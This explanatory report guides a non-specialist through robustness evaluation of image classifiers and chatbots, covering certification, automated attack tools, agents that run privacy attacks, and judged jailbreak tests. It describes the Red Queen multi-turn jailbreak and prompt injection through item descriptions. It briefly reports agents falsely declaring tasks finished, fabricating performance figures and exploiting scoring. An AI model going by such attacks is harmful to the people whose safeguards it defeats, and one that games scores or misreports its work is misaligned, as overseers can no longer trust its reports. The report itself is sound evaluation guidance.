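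Sharma and colleagues keep a reproduction record for each candidate. It lists the source of the code, the results claimed in the original paper, whether the team reproduced them, and the program's inputs and outputs. A result counts as reproduced if it is within 3% of the published one.

Knowing each program's inputs and outputs makes it possible to connect programs that were written separately. One defence, for example, looks for suspicious training images and produces a list of ones and zeros. The next program takes a set of images as input, so Landseer adds a step that removes every image marked with a one. Some programs produce only a final score, so they have nothing to pass to another program.

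The team then packs each working defence into a container, which bundles a program with the exact versions of everything it needs. Containers behave much the same on any suitable machine, even if the defences inside them need different versions of Python. Every container in Landseer reads data from one fixed folder and settings from another, and writes results to a third. The software can therefore run the defences in many orders without anyone rewriting them.

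The team used this to test more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 and found that defences often interfere with one another. For example, adversarial training conflicted with watermarking, in which the owner teaches the model some odd responses so that they can recognise a stolen copy later. The order of two steps could also matter. If the marketplace adds a robustness defence to a classifier that already has a watermark, it should check both again.

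Landseer packages defences, but its approach would also suit an attack test. The marketplace's engineers could write a short record for ART with the version, the settings and the result on a model with a known score, then put everything in a container. A year later they could repeat the test on the retrained classifier even if ART had changed. The container also keeps the attacks fixed, so the engineers should occasionally run a current version of ART too, because an improving score on the old test might mean only that its attacks are outdated.

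### Shared code for certificates

Cullen and colleagues propose that researchers build shared certification code modeled on OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy. Differential privacy adds noise to calculations so that the results reveal very little about any one person's data. OpenDP's contributors provide tested building blocks, so a company doesn't have to program the mathematics itself.

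The comparison is apt because in both fields a small programming error can invalidate a guarantee without any visible sign. A statistic with too little noise looks normal, and so does a false certificate. If every research group writes its own certifier, each has to find its own mistakes. With a shared program, fixing a mistake found by one group would protect everyone who installs the update, as it does when a vulnerability in ordinary software is published and patched.

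Randomized smoothing would be the easiest method to start with. It uses only the model's predictions, so the same code for adding noise, counting votes and calculating the radius could work with almost any classifier. Shared code for bound propagation would take more work, because it needs a correct rule for every type of layer and someone to add new rules as network designs change.

A differentially private calculation keeps its guarantee whatever data a company puts into it, so users can rely on a component that experts have checked once. A robustness certificate, however, depends on the weights of one model. Shared code would make the certificate calculation more trustworthy, but each company would still have to run it for its own classifier and again after retraining.

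The project would also need maintainers for much longer than three or four years. Abandoned OpenDP-style code could be worse than none, because companies would go on trusting it. The proposal still seems worthwhile, because it addresses a problem that researchers have found in certification software and requires work they already know how to do.

### Checks before adopting a tool

The analyst can do some of the checking personally and ask the engineers to show the results of the rest.

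| Question | How to find out | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool include the attacks that matter? | Compare its list of attacks with the threat model | It changes only pixel values, but sellers crop photographs |
| Is anyone maintaining it? | Look at the project's page for the last commit, the reply to recent problem reports and any archive notice | Nobody has replied to a report for months |
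| Does it work with the company's software? | Have an engineer install it and run an example from its documentation | It needs an old version of PyTorch |
| Does it give the right answer on a known case? | Run it on a public model and compare the score with the published one | The scores differ by several points and nobody can explain why |
| Does a verifier's result make sense? | Run it at two or three budgets | The certified share rises with the budget |
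| Does a verifier allow for rounding? | Look in its documentation | It assumes exact arithmetic, and the weights came from an outsider |
| Can the company repeat the test next year? | Ask for the container and the exact version number | The settings exist only on one engineer's laptop |

The fourth check, reproducing a known score, is worth the most effort because it shows that the tool runs and that the engineers have set the budget correctly. This matters more than the date of the tool's last commit. An inactive tool that passes is a reasonable choice for a single test. If the company will repeat the test every time it retrains the classifier, it is better to have an active tool, or an engineer who has agreed to repair the inactive one.

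Security staff can check an attack library with the usual vulnerability databases and scanners, because it is ordinary software that many organisations run in the same version. They don't have this advantage when they judge the model itself. The library and its dependencies will have access to the classifier's weights and to sellers' photographs. Sharma and colleagues leave the danger of malicious research code to a company's normal risk assessment, which the analyst already knows how to do.

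## Automated evaluation of classifiers and language models

Newer programs automate some of the choices that an attack library leaves to its user. If the automated choices were good, the marketplace's analyst could test the classifier without hiring a specialist.

### Auto-ART

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents a free program that runs a robustness evaluation from start to finish. Auto-ART is short for Automated Adversarial Robustness Testing and is a different project from the ART library. It includes more than 50 attacks and works in six phases:

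1. It looks for signs of gradient masking and estimates the model's robustness without attacking it.
2. It attacks the model under several distances (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) as well as spatial and semantic changes, using a record of earlier results to choose the attacks.
3. It evaluates defences.
4. It matches the results to regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act.
5. It writes a report.
6. It compares the results with preset thresholds and returns a pass or a fail.

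The estimate in the first phase, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), uses the values in the network's last hidden layer. The program finds the centre of each category there, then compares the average distance between centres, d_inter, with the average distance from an image to its own centre, d_intra:

$$\text{RDI}=\frac{d_{\text{inter}}-d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}}.$$

If the centres are 10 units apart and images lie 3 units from their own centre, the RDI is 0.7. Talluri counts any score above 0.7 as high robustness. The idea is that an attacker has to push an image further if the categories are well separated.

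To detect gradient masking, Auto-ART computes the gradient of the loss at each test image and averages the gradients' lengths. An average above 0.1 is a warning sign. The other two signs are white-box and black-box attack results that differ by more than 0.15, and gradients that change a lot when the program adds slight noise to the image. According to one description, Auto-ART flags a model if at least two of the three signs appear, but according to another, it uses only the average gradient length.

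The gradient-length rule would miss some of the most obvious cases of masking. The small network that rounded its inputs had a gradient of zero, below the 0.1 threshold, so it would pass. Without the rounding, the same network has a gradient length of about 0.76 under cross-entropy loss, so the rule would flag it although nothing is masked. The 0.76 doesn't mean much, because Talluri chose the threshold for image classifiers, but a rule that flags only gradients above a threshold can't catch a gradient of zero. The comparison with a black-box attack should catch it, but slight noise would usually leave the gradient at zero, so only one of the three signs would appear, and the program requires two.

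Talluri tested the screening on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Ranking them by RDI agreed with ranking them by accuracy under AutoAttack on 42 of the 45 possible pairs. Talluri had set the RDI thresholds on the same ten models, which makes this agreement less impressive. All ten also come from a ranking of robust classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary classifier would get a low score. An ordinary classifier may separate its categories just as well on unaltered images.

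The masking check flagged the two models, out of ten, with the lowest accuracy under attack. Talluri takes the low accuracy as a sign that the warnings were right. But masking makes a model look more robust than it is, and a simpler explanation for the warnings is that less robust models have steeper losses and therefore larger gradients.

Talluri also reports a detection rate of 92% but defines it in two ways. The abstract defines it as the share of flagged models that had masked gradients, while the body defines it as the share of models with known masking that the program caught (11 of 12). An analyst would want both figures, since the first shows how far to trust a warning and the second how far to trust the absence of one. Talluri chose the gradient threshold to reach 92% on those 12 models, so the rate on new models could well be lower.

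The most useful result came from the attacks. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy under the most damaging distance was 23.5 percentage points lower than under ℓ∞ alone. (The abstract describes this figure as the gap between average and worst case, but the body gives that gap as 11.2 points.) The size of the drop depends on the budgets chosen for each distance, but testing only ℓ∞ would have missed it.

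Auto-ART can also certify a model by randomized smoothing, but it takes the vote over 100 or 1,000 noisy copies of each input instead of the usual 100,000. With σ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.001, the largest radius a unanimous vote can certify is about 0.75 with 100 copies and about 1.9 with 100,000. A non-specialist might attribute the small radii to the model rather than to the small number of copies.

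The program's overall security score is more misleading. It is

$$S = 0.4\,\text{Acc}+0.4\,(1-\overline{\text{ASR}})+0.2\,\text{CertRob},$$

where Acc is clean accuracy, CertRob is the certified share and the middle term uses the average success rate of the attacks. Suppose the marketplace runs ten attacks on two classifiers. The robust one is 90% accurate, has certificates for 41% of images, and loses 29% of its correct answers to every attack. Its score is 0.73. The ordinary one is 97% accurate with no certificates, and nine of the attacks fail on it completely while the tenth succeeds on every image. Its score is 0.75, although a seller who knows the tenth attack can get anything past it.

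All of these results come from Talluri's own single-author preprint and cover only CIFAR-10. Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need resetting for other data. A convincing independent test would use masked and unmasked models that were not used to set the thresholds.

### Agents that run privacy attacks

Auto-ART follows a fixed sequence. A language model can instead decide what to do next, using tools and reacting to the results. *AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents such an agent for people who need to assess a machine-learning service but don't know how to attack one.

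AttackPilot mainly runs attacks on privacy and ownership. An attacker uses membership inference and attribute inference to learn about the people in the data, data reconstruction to recover training images, and model stealing to copy the model. These attacks usually involve training a shadow model, which imitates the target so that the attacker can study it. The tester has to find a suitable dataset and labels, then choose a network design and training settings. A poor choice at any step weakens the attack, which makes the service look safer.

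The user describes what the service does, how to reach it, and the format of its inputs and outputs. A controller agent decides which attacks are possible and starts a separate agent for each. Each attack agent can only take actions from a short list, such as choosing a dataset or setting parameters, and each action comes with written guidance. At the end, it writes a report that explains the risk and suggests defences.

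Wu and colleagues tested AttackPilot on 20 image services, made from five datasets and four network designs. With GPT-4o as the language model, AttackPilot completed every attack that applied, in about 17 minutes and for about $0.63 per run. A general-purpose research agent, given the same materials, completed 26.3% of its runs. The table compares AttackPilot's average results with those of a human expert.

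| Attack | AttackPilot | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference (accuracy) | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Attribute inference (accuracy) | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Model stealing (accuracy of the copy) | 52.0% | 49.2% |
| Data reconstruction (error, lower is better) | 0.0520 | 0.0513 |

The expert used an existing assessment tool with its default settings and did not tune the attacks for each service. "Near-expert" therefore means close to an expert's first attempt. However, the expert knew how the researchers had trained each target and used the same network design. Some individual results were also weaker than the averages. On one face-recognition service, AttackPilot inferred the private attribute with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the expert.

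AttackPilot also had the unused half of each target's dataset in its working environment, so a good match was always available. The marketplace might lack this advantage because its photographs may not resemble any public collection.

The general-purpose agent sometimes declared the job finished without running an attack, chose a dataset that didn't contain the attribute it was supposed to infer, or made up performance figures. Wu and colleagues designed AttackPilot to prevent such errors, but its performance still depends on the language model it uses. Two open models, Mixtral and Llama 3.1, often repeated one action until they ran out of steps. Newer models did better; o3-mini succeeded on all 20 services and DeepSeek-V3 on 18.

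An agent can also finish its work and still produce a bad test. When Wu and colleagues gave the general-purpose agent only the controller-and-helpers structure, it completed 78% of its runs but chose datasets and settings at random. On one service, its membership inference was 19.1% accurate, compared with 73.5% for the full AttackPilot. If half the test records were members, as is common, guessing would be 50% accurate and reversing every answer would be 81% accurate. The 19% therefore suggests a fault in the test, though an analyst might conclude from it that the service was safe.

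Only Wu and colleagues themselves checked the reports for accuracy. They leave a study with non-experts, the intended readers, for later work, and have run only a first trial of adversarial examples.

### Agents against published defences

Evading a classifier with an unusual defence is harder, because the tester has to adapt the attack to the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language-model agents can do this unaided. It contains 51 implementations of published image defences, taken from the original research code or other people's versions of it, and 24 defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. The agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy by more than half.

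The researchers split the job into four steps, which shows where agents fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code at the time, got this far on the 51 defences:

| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Obtain gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

On 20 defences, the agent failed before it started an attack, often because the defence processed images in a complicated way. None of the tested models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. In one case, an agent couldn't compute a defence's gradient and substituted a formula that added up the pixel values. The program then ran normally but gave the attack a useless direction.

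In the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and a combination of agents broke 37%. The same combination broke 87% of the teaching exercises. A vendor's demonstration on a tidy example is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will perform on a company's own code.

Agents have become much better at programming since then, so the 37% is probably out of date. Work on language models also suggests this. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that wrote new attack algorithms and tested them in a loop, and the best algorithms beat more than 30 published methods. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning earlier attacks, and the agents did much worse without a library of them. The researchers also allowed a person to step in if an agent got stuck or began to exploit the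 scoring instead of improving the attack.

*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated search. That is a sensible minimum, and it is cheap. Carlini and colleagues paid between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version of the benchmark. But when an agent fails, the analyst can't easily tell whether the defence was strong or the agent never got the code to run, so the marketplace should ask which of the four steps the agent reached.

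### Why language models need a different test

Suppose the marketplace also adds a chatbot that answers questions from buyers and sellers. It mustn't reveal other customers' details or help someone commit fraud. An attacker may try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. They may also try prompt injection, hiding instructions in text the chatbot reads, such as an item description.

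A perturbation budget makes little sense for language models. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning, whereas translating the sentence into French changes every word and keeps the meaning. More importantly, a jailbreaker writes the whole prompt, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Certificates for language models are rare, partly because an attacker can replace the whole prompt. A proof that the answer stays the same after any three word replacements would therefore be nearly useless. Acceptable answers are also hard to define. A verifier can check that one of a classifier's scores stays above the others, but a chatbot can refuse in thousands of acceptable ways, and nobody has a formula for "harmful" that a verifier could use. For the large networks behind chatbots, bounds are also loose and take a lot of computation.

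Searching for attacks is harder too. PGD changes each pixel value slightly, but a language model reads tokens (words or parts of words), and an attacker can only swap one token for another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker who adds 20 to a prompt has about 10⁹⁴ combinations to choose from. Gradients give only a rough guide to which replacements to try. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers first treated the problem like adversarial images. They tested defences with old lists of malicious prompts or with general-purpose searches on a small computing budget, while skilled people kept finding attacks that those tests had missed.

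### Prompts, target, judge and score

An automated test of a language model has four parts. A prompt source supplies the attacks, the target answers them, a judge decides whether each attack succeeded, and a score sums up the decisions.

The prompt source can be a fixed list or a second language model that rewrites its prompts in response to the target's answers. Fixed lists are inexpensive and let a company compare results from month to month, but they contain only known attacks. The choice can change which model looks safest. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network-equipment company Cisco, found that leading models ranked differently when the attacker could continue the conversation than when each attack was a single message. *The Attacker Moves Second* and *AutoDojo* (2026) report that attacks adapted to a particular defence get past many published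 defences for language models, although some that restrict the surrounding system still give protection.

Tests should target the chatbot as customers will use it, including its standing instructions, filters and access to data. A test of the model alone could miss an error in any of these.

The judge can be a simple rule, such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model. A rule is predictable but easy to fool. For example, it might count a response as a refusal when the chatbot apologises and then gives the harmful answer anyway. A language model handles more varied answers but also makes mistakes.

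The usual score is the share of attacks that succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead uses the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking a model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, but for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no jailbreak that worked in general for less than an estimated $14,000. An analyst can compare this cost, unlike a success rate, with what an attacker stands to gain. But the estimate holds only until someone finds a cheaper attack.

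Several free tools assemble these parts. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi compare some of them in the paper that introduces their own tool, *AVISE* (2026).

| Tool | What it does | Weaknesses according to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Scans a language model for known weaknesses | Relies heavily on fixed attack lists; high margin of error; hard to customise |
| PyRIT | Automates attacks on generative AI systems | Users must write many of the prompts; no formal report; few successes with single messages |
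| Giskard | Fits its attacks to a description of the model | Users can't configure test cases separately |
| Purple Llama | Tests for insecure generated code and filters inputs and outputs | Less suitable for other weaknesses |

For a first scan by someone without experience, garak looks like the easiest choice because it comes with ready-made attacks. PyRIT suits a team that wants to design its own. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a more general framework for building evaluations, and its users have to decide what to test and how to score it. These judgements rest largely on 2025 reviews by researchers with a rival tool, so a company should check the current versions of the tools.

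### AVISE and its judge

AVISE is a framework for building automated security tests. Lempinen and colleagues demonstrated it with a jailbreak called Red Queen, in which the user claims to be preventing a crime. For example, a user posing as a teacher asks for help stopping students from making fake passports, and tries over several messages to get instructions for making them. The test has 25 such conversations and comes in two versions, one with fixed messages and one in which a small language model rewrites each message after the first to fit the target's last reply. Another copy of the same small model acts as the judge.

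The researchers ran both versions on nine open models, then read all 450 conversations and recorded where the judge was wrong. The table shows the share of the 25 attacks that succeeded according to the judge and according to the researchers.

| Target | Fixed, judge | Fixed, people | Rewritten, judge | Rewritten, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 0% | 68% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
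| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 0% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 36% | 28% | 84% | 84% |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 36% | 4% | 40% | 44% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32% | 32% | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 52% | 8% | 40% | 24% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 20% | 0% | 12% | 8% |

Human judges found that the fixed messages succeeded in 8% of conversations and the rewritten ones in 48%. Conversations with fixed messages often went off topic because the next message no longer fitted what the target had just written. A company that ran only the fixed version would have known little about how vulnerable these models were.

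The judge agreed with human raters in 92% of the conversations with rewritten messages, but it put the attack's success rate at 40% for both Mistral 3.2 and Nemotron Nano, while the raters found 44% and 24%, respectively. With fixed messages, its accuracy fell to 79%, and about three-quarters of the successes it reported were false. For the last three models in the table, the judge's figures suggest that rewriting made the attack weaker, whereas the raters found that it made the attack stronger.

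A judge's two kinds of error affect the score differently. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate r is then

$$r = s\,p+f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

In the fixed version, s was 0.84 and f was 0.21, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a reported success rate of about 21%. In the rewritten version, f was 0.10. The judge was the same, so the difference came from the conversations. A company therefore can't assume that an accuracy measured in somebody else's test applies to its own. It can estimate s and f by having people label a sample of its conversations. If s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, a reported rate of 18% corresponds to a true rate of about 10%.

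Human labels are imperfect too. Lempinen and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are hard to classify, such as those that explain how to spot a crime but include details useful to a criminal.

Twenty-five conversations also leave a lot of uncertainty. For Qwen 3.5, the judge counted two successes in the rewritten version, which gives a 95% interval of 2% to 25%. This interval doesn't account for the judge's errors, and it treats the conversations as independent although they cover only six topics. By the human count, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 16% of conversations on one topic and 60% on another. The company could learn more from a seventh topic than from five more conversations on an old one. AVISE's own reports include a warning about the small number of runs and a recommendation for human review.

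### Zero successes in 100 attempts

Suppose the marketplace makes 100 independent attempts to jailbreak its chatbot, people check the answers, and no attempt succeeds. The success rate per attempt, p, could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a run of 100 failures would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03.$$

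A 3% success rate can be enough for an attacker, who needs only one success. If the true rate is at this limit, the same equation gives an attacker who also makes 100 independent attempts a 5% chance of failing every time, and so a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate could be this high even if all 100 attempts in the evaluation failed.

To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts to 5%, p has to be below about 0.0005. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 5,840 test attempts without a success, or about 58 for each attempt the company expects the attacker to make. If the company limits each account to 20 messages a day and blocks suspicious accounts after a day, it needs only about 1,170 test attempts for an attacker with one account. An attacker with five accounts can still make 100 attempts, which brings the requirement back to about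 5,840.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent. If 3% of prompts always work and the rest never do, an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen prompt 100 times has only a 3% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts. The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, so a thousand failures with prompts from an old list provide almost no evidence about a new kind of attack.

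If an automated judge flags 10% of harmless answers, as AVISE's did with rewritten messages, 5,840 harmless conversations produce about 584 false alarms for people to read. Missed successes are harder to deal with, because nobody looks at the conversations the judge passes. If the judge misses half of the successes, a result of zero in 100 attempts puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 6% instead of 3%.

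### What a non-specialist can check

Mink and colleagues' interviews suggest that many companies would not test at all without automated tests. A program that finds a real weakness for a few dollars is valuable even if it misses others.

The analyst can usually confirm such a finding. If a program returns an altered photograph that gets a banned item accepted, the analyst can look at it and upload it. If the program reports a successful jailbreak, the analyst can read the conversation. This requires no machine-learning knowledge, and a false alarm wastes only a little time.

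A non-specialist can't see the errors that produce a false clean result. The gradient-masking check may have passed a model with zero gradients, an agent may have trained its shadow model on the wrong data, or a judge may have overlooked harmful answers. In each case the program finishes normally and its report gives no warning of the error. Automated testing can therefore be worse than an obvious failure to test, because a company with a report has less reason to call in a specialist.

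The analyst can reduce the risk by first testing the program on systems with known weaknesses. The engineers could mask an undefended classifier's gradients with a rounding step and see whether Auto-ART flags it. For the chatbot, they could run the same test on a copy without its safety instructions, and give the judge 50 answers that people have already labelled. If the program misses the planted weaknesses, a clean result on the real system is very weak evidence that the system is secure. If it finds them, the company still needs a specialist to consider attacks that the program doesn't include, but that work may take a day or two instead of several weeks.

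## Reporting the result and deciding on release

The marketplace's analyst will probably decide from a written report, without having watched the test. A line such as "64% robust" isn't enough, because the analyst needs to know which attacks the engineers ran, what they left out, and whether the figures describe the classifier about to go live.

### A report on the 1,000 photographs

Here is a short report on the example with 1,000 test images. All the details are invented.

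| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Banned-goods classifier, version 2.3, with the fingerprint of its file |
| Running system | 32-bit arithmetic, one photograph at a time, on the live server's hardware and software |
| Threat model | The seller has the model's weights and can change every colour value of the resized photograph by up to 8/255 (ℓ∞) |
| Data | Random sample of 1,000 labelled uploads that played no part in training or in choosing the model |
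| Attacks | AutoAttack with standard settings; PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts |
| Verifier | Ten minutes per photograph; assumes exact arithmetic; the company trained the weights itself |
| Results | 900 right before any attack, 640 right after every attack, 410 right and certified, 230 undecided |
| Uncertainty | 41% certified and 64% under attack, each give or take three points; a better attack could lower the 64% further |
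| Checks | Largest change measured was eight brightness steps; accuracy fell to zero with no limit on changes |
| Untested routes | Cropping, stickers, new camera angles, trial and error through the website, poisoning, changes made before resizing |
| Test again | After any change to the model or the running system, after a relevant new attack, and in any case within a year |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file, and it changes if the file does. Security staff already use such codes to check downloads, so the analyst can confirm that the file on the server is the one the engineers tested. The report gives the results as counts, so it is clear what the percentages refer to.

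The analyst should read the list of untested routes before the results. Sellers had cropped or obscured the photographs of 30 of the last 100 banned items that staff removed, but this test included no cropped photographs.

### Recording the tools

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets, software components and tools in an AI system. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that it also cover the software behind a robustness test, because the tool's name alone doesn't show which version produced the result. Their record contains:

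- the address of the tool's repository and the exact commit or release;
- the date of the test;
- the tool's dependencies and the framework version it supports;
- the settings;
- the tool's known limitations;
- its maintenance status, with the date of the check and the rule behind the label.

The date and the rule matter because a record that says only "active" can quickly become misleading. ART counted as active in January 2026, but its last recorded commit was in 2025. Without a newer commit, it would have become inactive under the study's 180-day rule by the end of June.

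The record doesn't show that the engineers chose a suitable attack, so it can't replace the rest of the report. Owotogbe and colleagues also suggest keeping the container and dependency files, in case the original project changes or disappears.

### Comparing the result with a requirement

The analyst needs a minimum to compare the results with, and the marketplace can derive one from its costs. In the earlier triage, a disguised item that got through cost 50 times as much as an ordinary mistake, attacks made up 0.5% of uploads, and the robust classifier lost seven points of clean accuracy. With those figures, it pays for itself if its accuracy under attack is above

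$$\frac{0.07\times 0.995}{0.005\times 50}\approx 0.28.$$

The company might add a safety allowance and require 35%.

For the 1,000 test photographs, true robust accuracy lies between 41% and 64%. For new photographs of the same kind, sampling error widens the range to 38–67%. Each end has about a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the range holds with roughly 95% confidence.

| Required robust accuracy | Result | What could settle it |
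|---|---|---|
| 35% | Supported | Already settled |
| 40% | Undecided | About 10,000 photographs, if the certified share stays at 41% |
| 55% | Undecided | A stronger attack or a sharper verifier |
| 70% | Refuted | Already settled; the company needs a different model |

To settle the 55% requirement, the engineers have to work on the 230 undecided photographs. If they certify another 171, the certified share rises to 58.1%, and its lower limit is just above 55%. If they find adversarial examples for another 121, accuracy under attack falls to 51.9%, and its upper limit is just below 55%. Adding more photographs alone wouldn't settle the requirement, because even with 10,000 of them, the same percentages would give a range from 40% to 65%.

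They could give the verifier more time, try a second one, or hire a specialist to design an adaptive attack. These efforts may only partly succeed. Suppose the verifier certifies 100 more photographs and a new attack defeats another 100. Robust accuracy on the test photographs is then between 51% and 54%, which is too low, but the range for new photographs is 48% to 57%. A larger sample would then help.

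A single combined score would hide all this. The average of 41% and 64% is 52.5%, which looks like a narrow failure against 55%, although the classifier may well pass. A second classifier with 52% certified and 53% under attack has the same average. Testing on 5,000 photographs would probably show that the second classifier fails, but the first would remain undecided.

In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) combine ratings of many security measures into separate scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability. This is better than one total, because good protection against model theft can't make up for letting banned items through. But the analyst would still need the test results, since an integrity score doesn't show whether a requirement is undecided or refuted.

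The average over all uploads can also hide a problem, because sellers have a reason to disguise only banned items and the classifier may be less robust on those. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 photographs show banned items and 41 of them have certificates. The share is still 41%, but with so few photographs the margin is almost ten points, which puts the lower limit at about 31%. The engineers can no longer conclude that the classifier meets a requirement of 35% for banned items. They should report the result for banned items separately and collect more photographs of them.

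### Release, restrict or wait

Breier and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers usually try to lower risk by making the model more robust, while risk managers can also avoid a risk, transfer it or accept it. The marketplace has similar choices if the 55% requirement stays undecided:

- It can reduce the risk by having staff check uploads in the categories where banned items are most common.
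- It can avoid part of the risk by not relying on the classifier for the most dangerous goods.
- It can transfer some of the cost through insurance or a supplier's contract, though buyers would still face the banned items.
- It can accept the risk, in which case the report should name the manager who did so.

The classifier meets the 35% requirement for small pixel changes to ordinary uploads. It would be premature to approve it for unsupervised use, because nobody has tested it against the cropping that sellers already use. A sensible decision is to run it alongside the existing checks while the engineers test cropped photographs and collect more banned items. If the classifier catches fewer than 28% of disguised banned items, it costs more than it saves.

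### When to repeat the evaluation

The report should state which changes make its results invalid, so that the engineers don't have to ask the analyst about every update.

| Change | Certificates | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Compute all of them again | Repeat in full |
| Compression | Compute all of them again | Repeat in full |
| Hardware, software library or batch size | Keep them only if the proof allows for the new rounding | Check clean accuracy on the new system, then repeat the attacks there |
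| Resizing or other preprocessing | Compute them for the new inputs | Repeat with the new preprocessing |
| A new attack within the same budget | Keep them | Run it on the undecided photographs |
| New seller behaviour or access | Check whether the old distance and budget still make sense | Write a new threat model first |

Compression makes a model smaller or faster, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. A compressed model still needs testing, even if its clean accuracy hardly changes, because rounding changes the weights and can void a certificate, just as retraining did for the two-unit network.

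A new attack requires much less work. The 410 certificates already cover every change within the budget, and the engineers have adversarial examples for another 260 photographs, so the new attack can change the result only for the remaining 230. It's worth trying on some certified photographs as well, because a success there would mean that the proof is faulty or that the running system differs from the one the proof describes.

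The engineers can keep the 260 adversarial examples for a quick check after each update. If the new classifier gets most of them wrong, it still has the old weakness. Classifying them correctly is only weak evidence of an improvement, because the attack calculated them for the old weights.

The marketplace should also set an expiry date for the report. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that an old evaluation can create false confidence if it doesn't reflect current attacks or changes in the underlying software. The one-year limit in the example is a judgement, and a company that faces frequent attacks may want a shorter one.

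### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. That category includes systems for recruitment, education and border control, as well as safety components of some products. A filter for banned goods probably falls outside it, though the marketplace should ask a lawyer.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. Article 15 doesn't set a minimum percentage, a perturbation budget or a test method, but it tasks the Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness.

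Its vocabulary also differs from that of researchers. The paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup systems as one solution. Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, together with poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, and the provider must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. An analyst who read only the paragraph on robustness could miss the rule that matters most for an evasion test.

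*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page turns the article into yes-or-no questions, including whether the company has completed and recorded its robustness test reports. The checklist can reveal a missing report, but a company could answer yes to that question whether its classifier's certified accuracy was 41% or 4%.

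The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and changed when the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15, take effect. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists no change to the content of Article 15 among the main changes.

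The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on their availability, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the obligations could begin before the standards are complete. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that many of the standards and guidelines are still in development. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which may define "appropriate" more precisely.

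A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The provision doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, so a company that relies on this exemption should record what changed in each update and get legal advice before a major one. The technical reasons for retesting apply whether or not the system is exempt.

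### Standards and voluntary guidance

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2) is more specific about method. The British standards body's catalogue lists the 2023 edition as current. The standard explains how developers can use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. The developer describes the network precisely, states the requirement as mathematics, and applies a method that ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, the same three outcomes that a verifier reports.

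For stability, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes, the standard also requires the developer to state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property to prove. Two networks are comparable only if they perform the same task and the developer checks the same objective over the same range of inputs. Comparing certified accuracy at two different budgets would break this rule.

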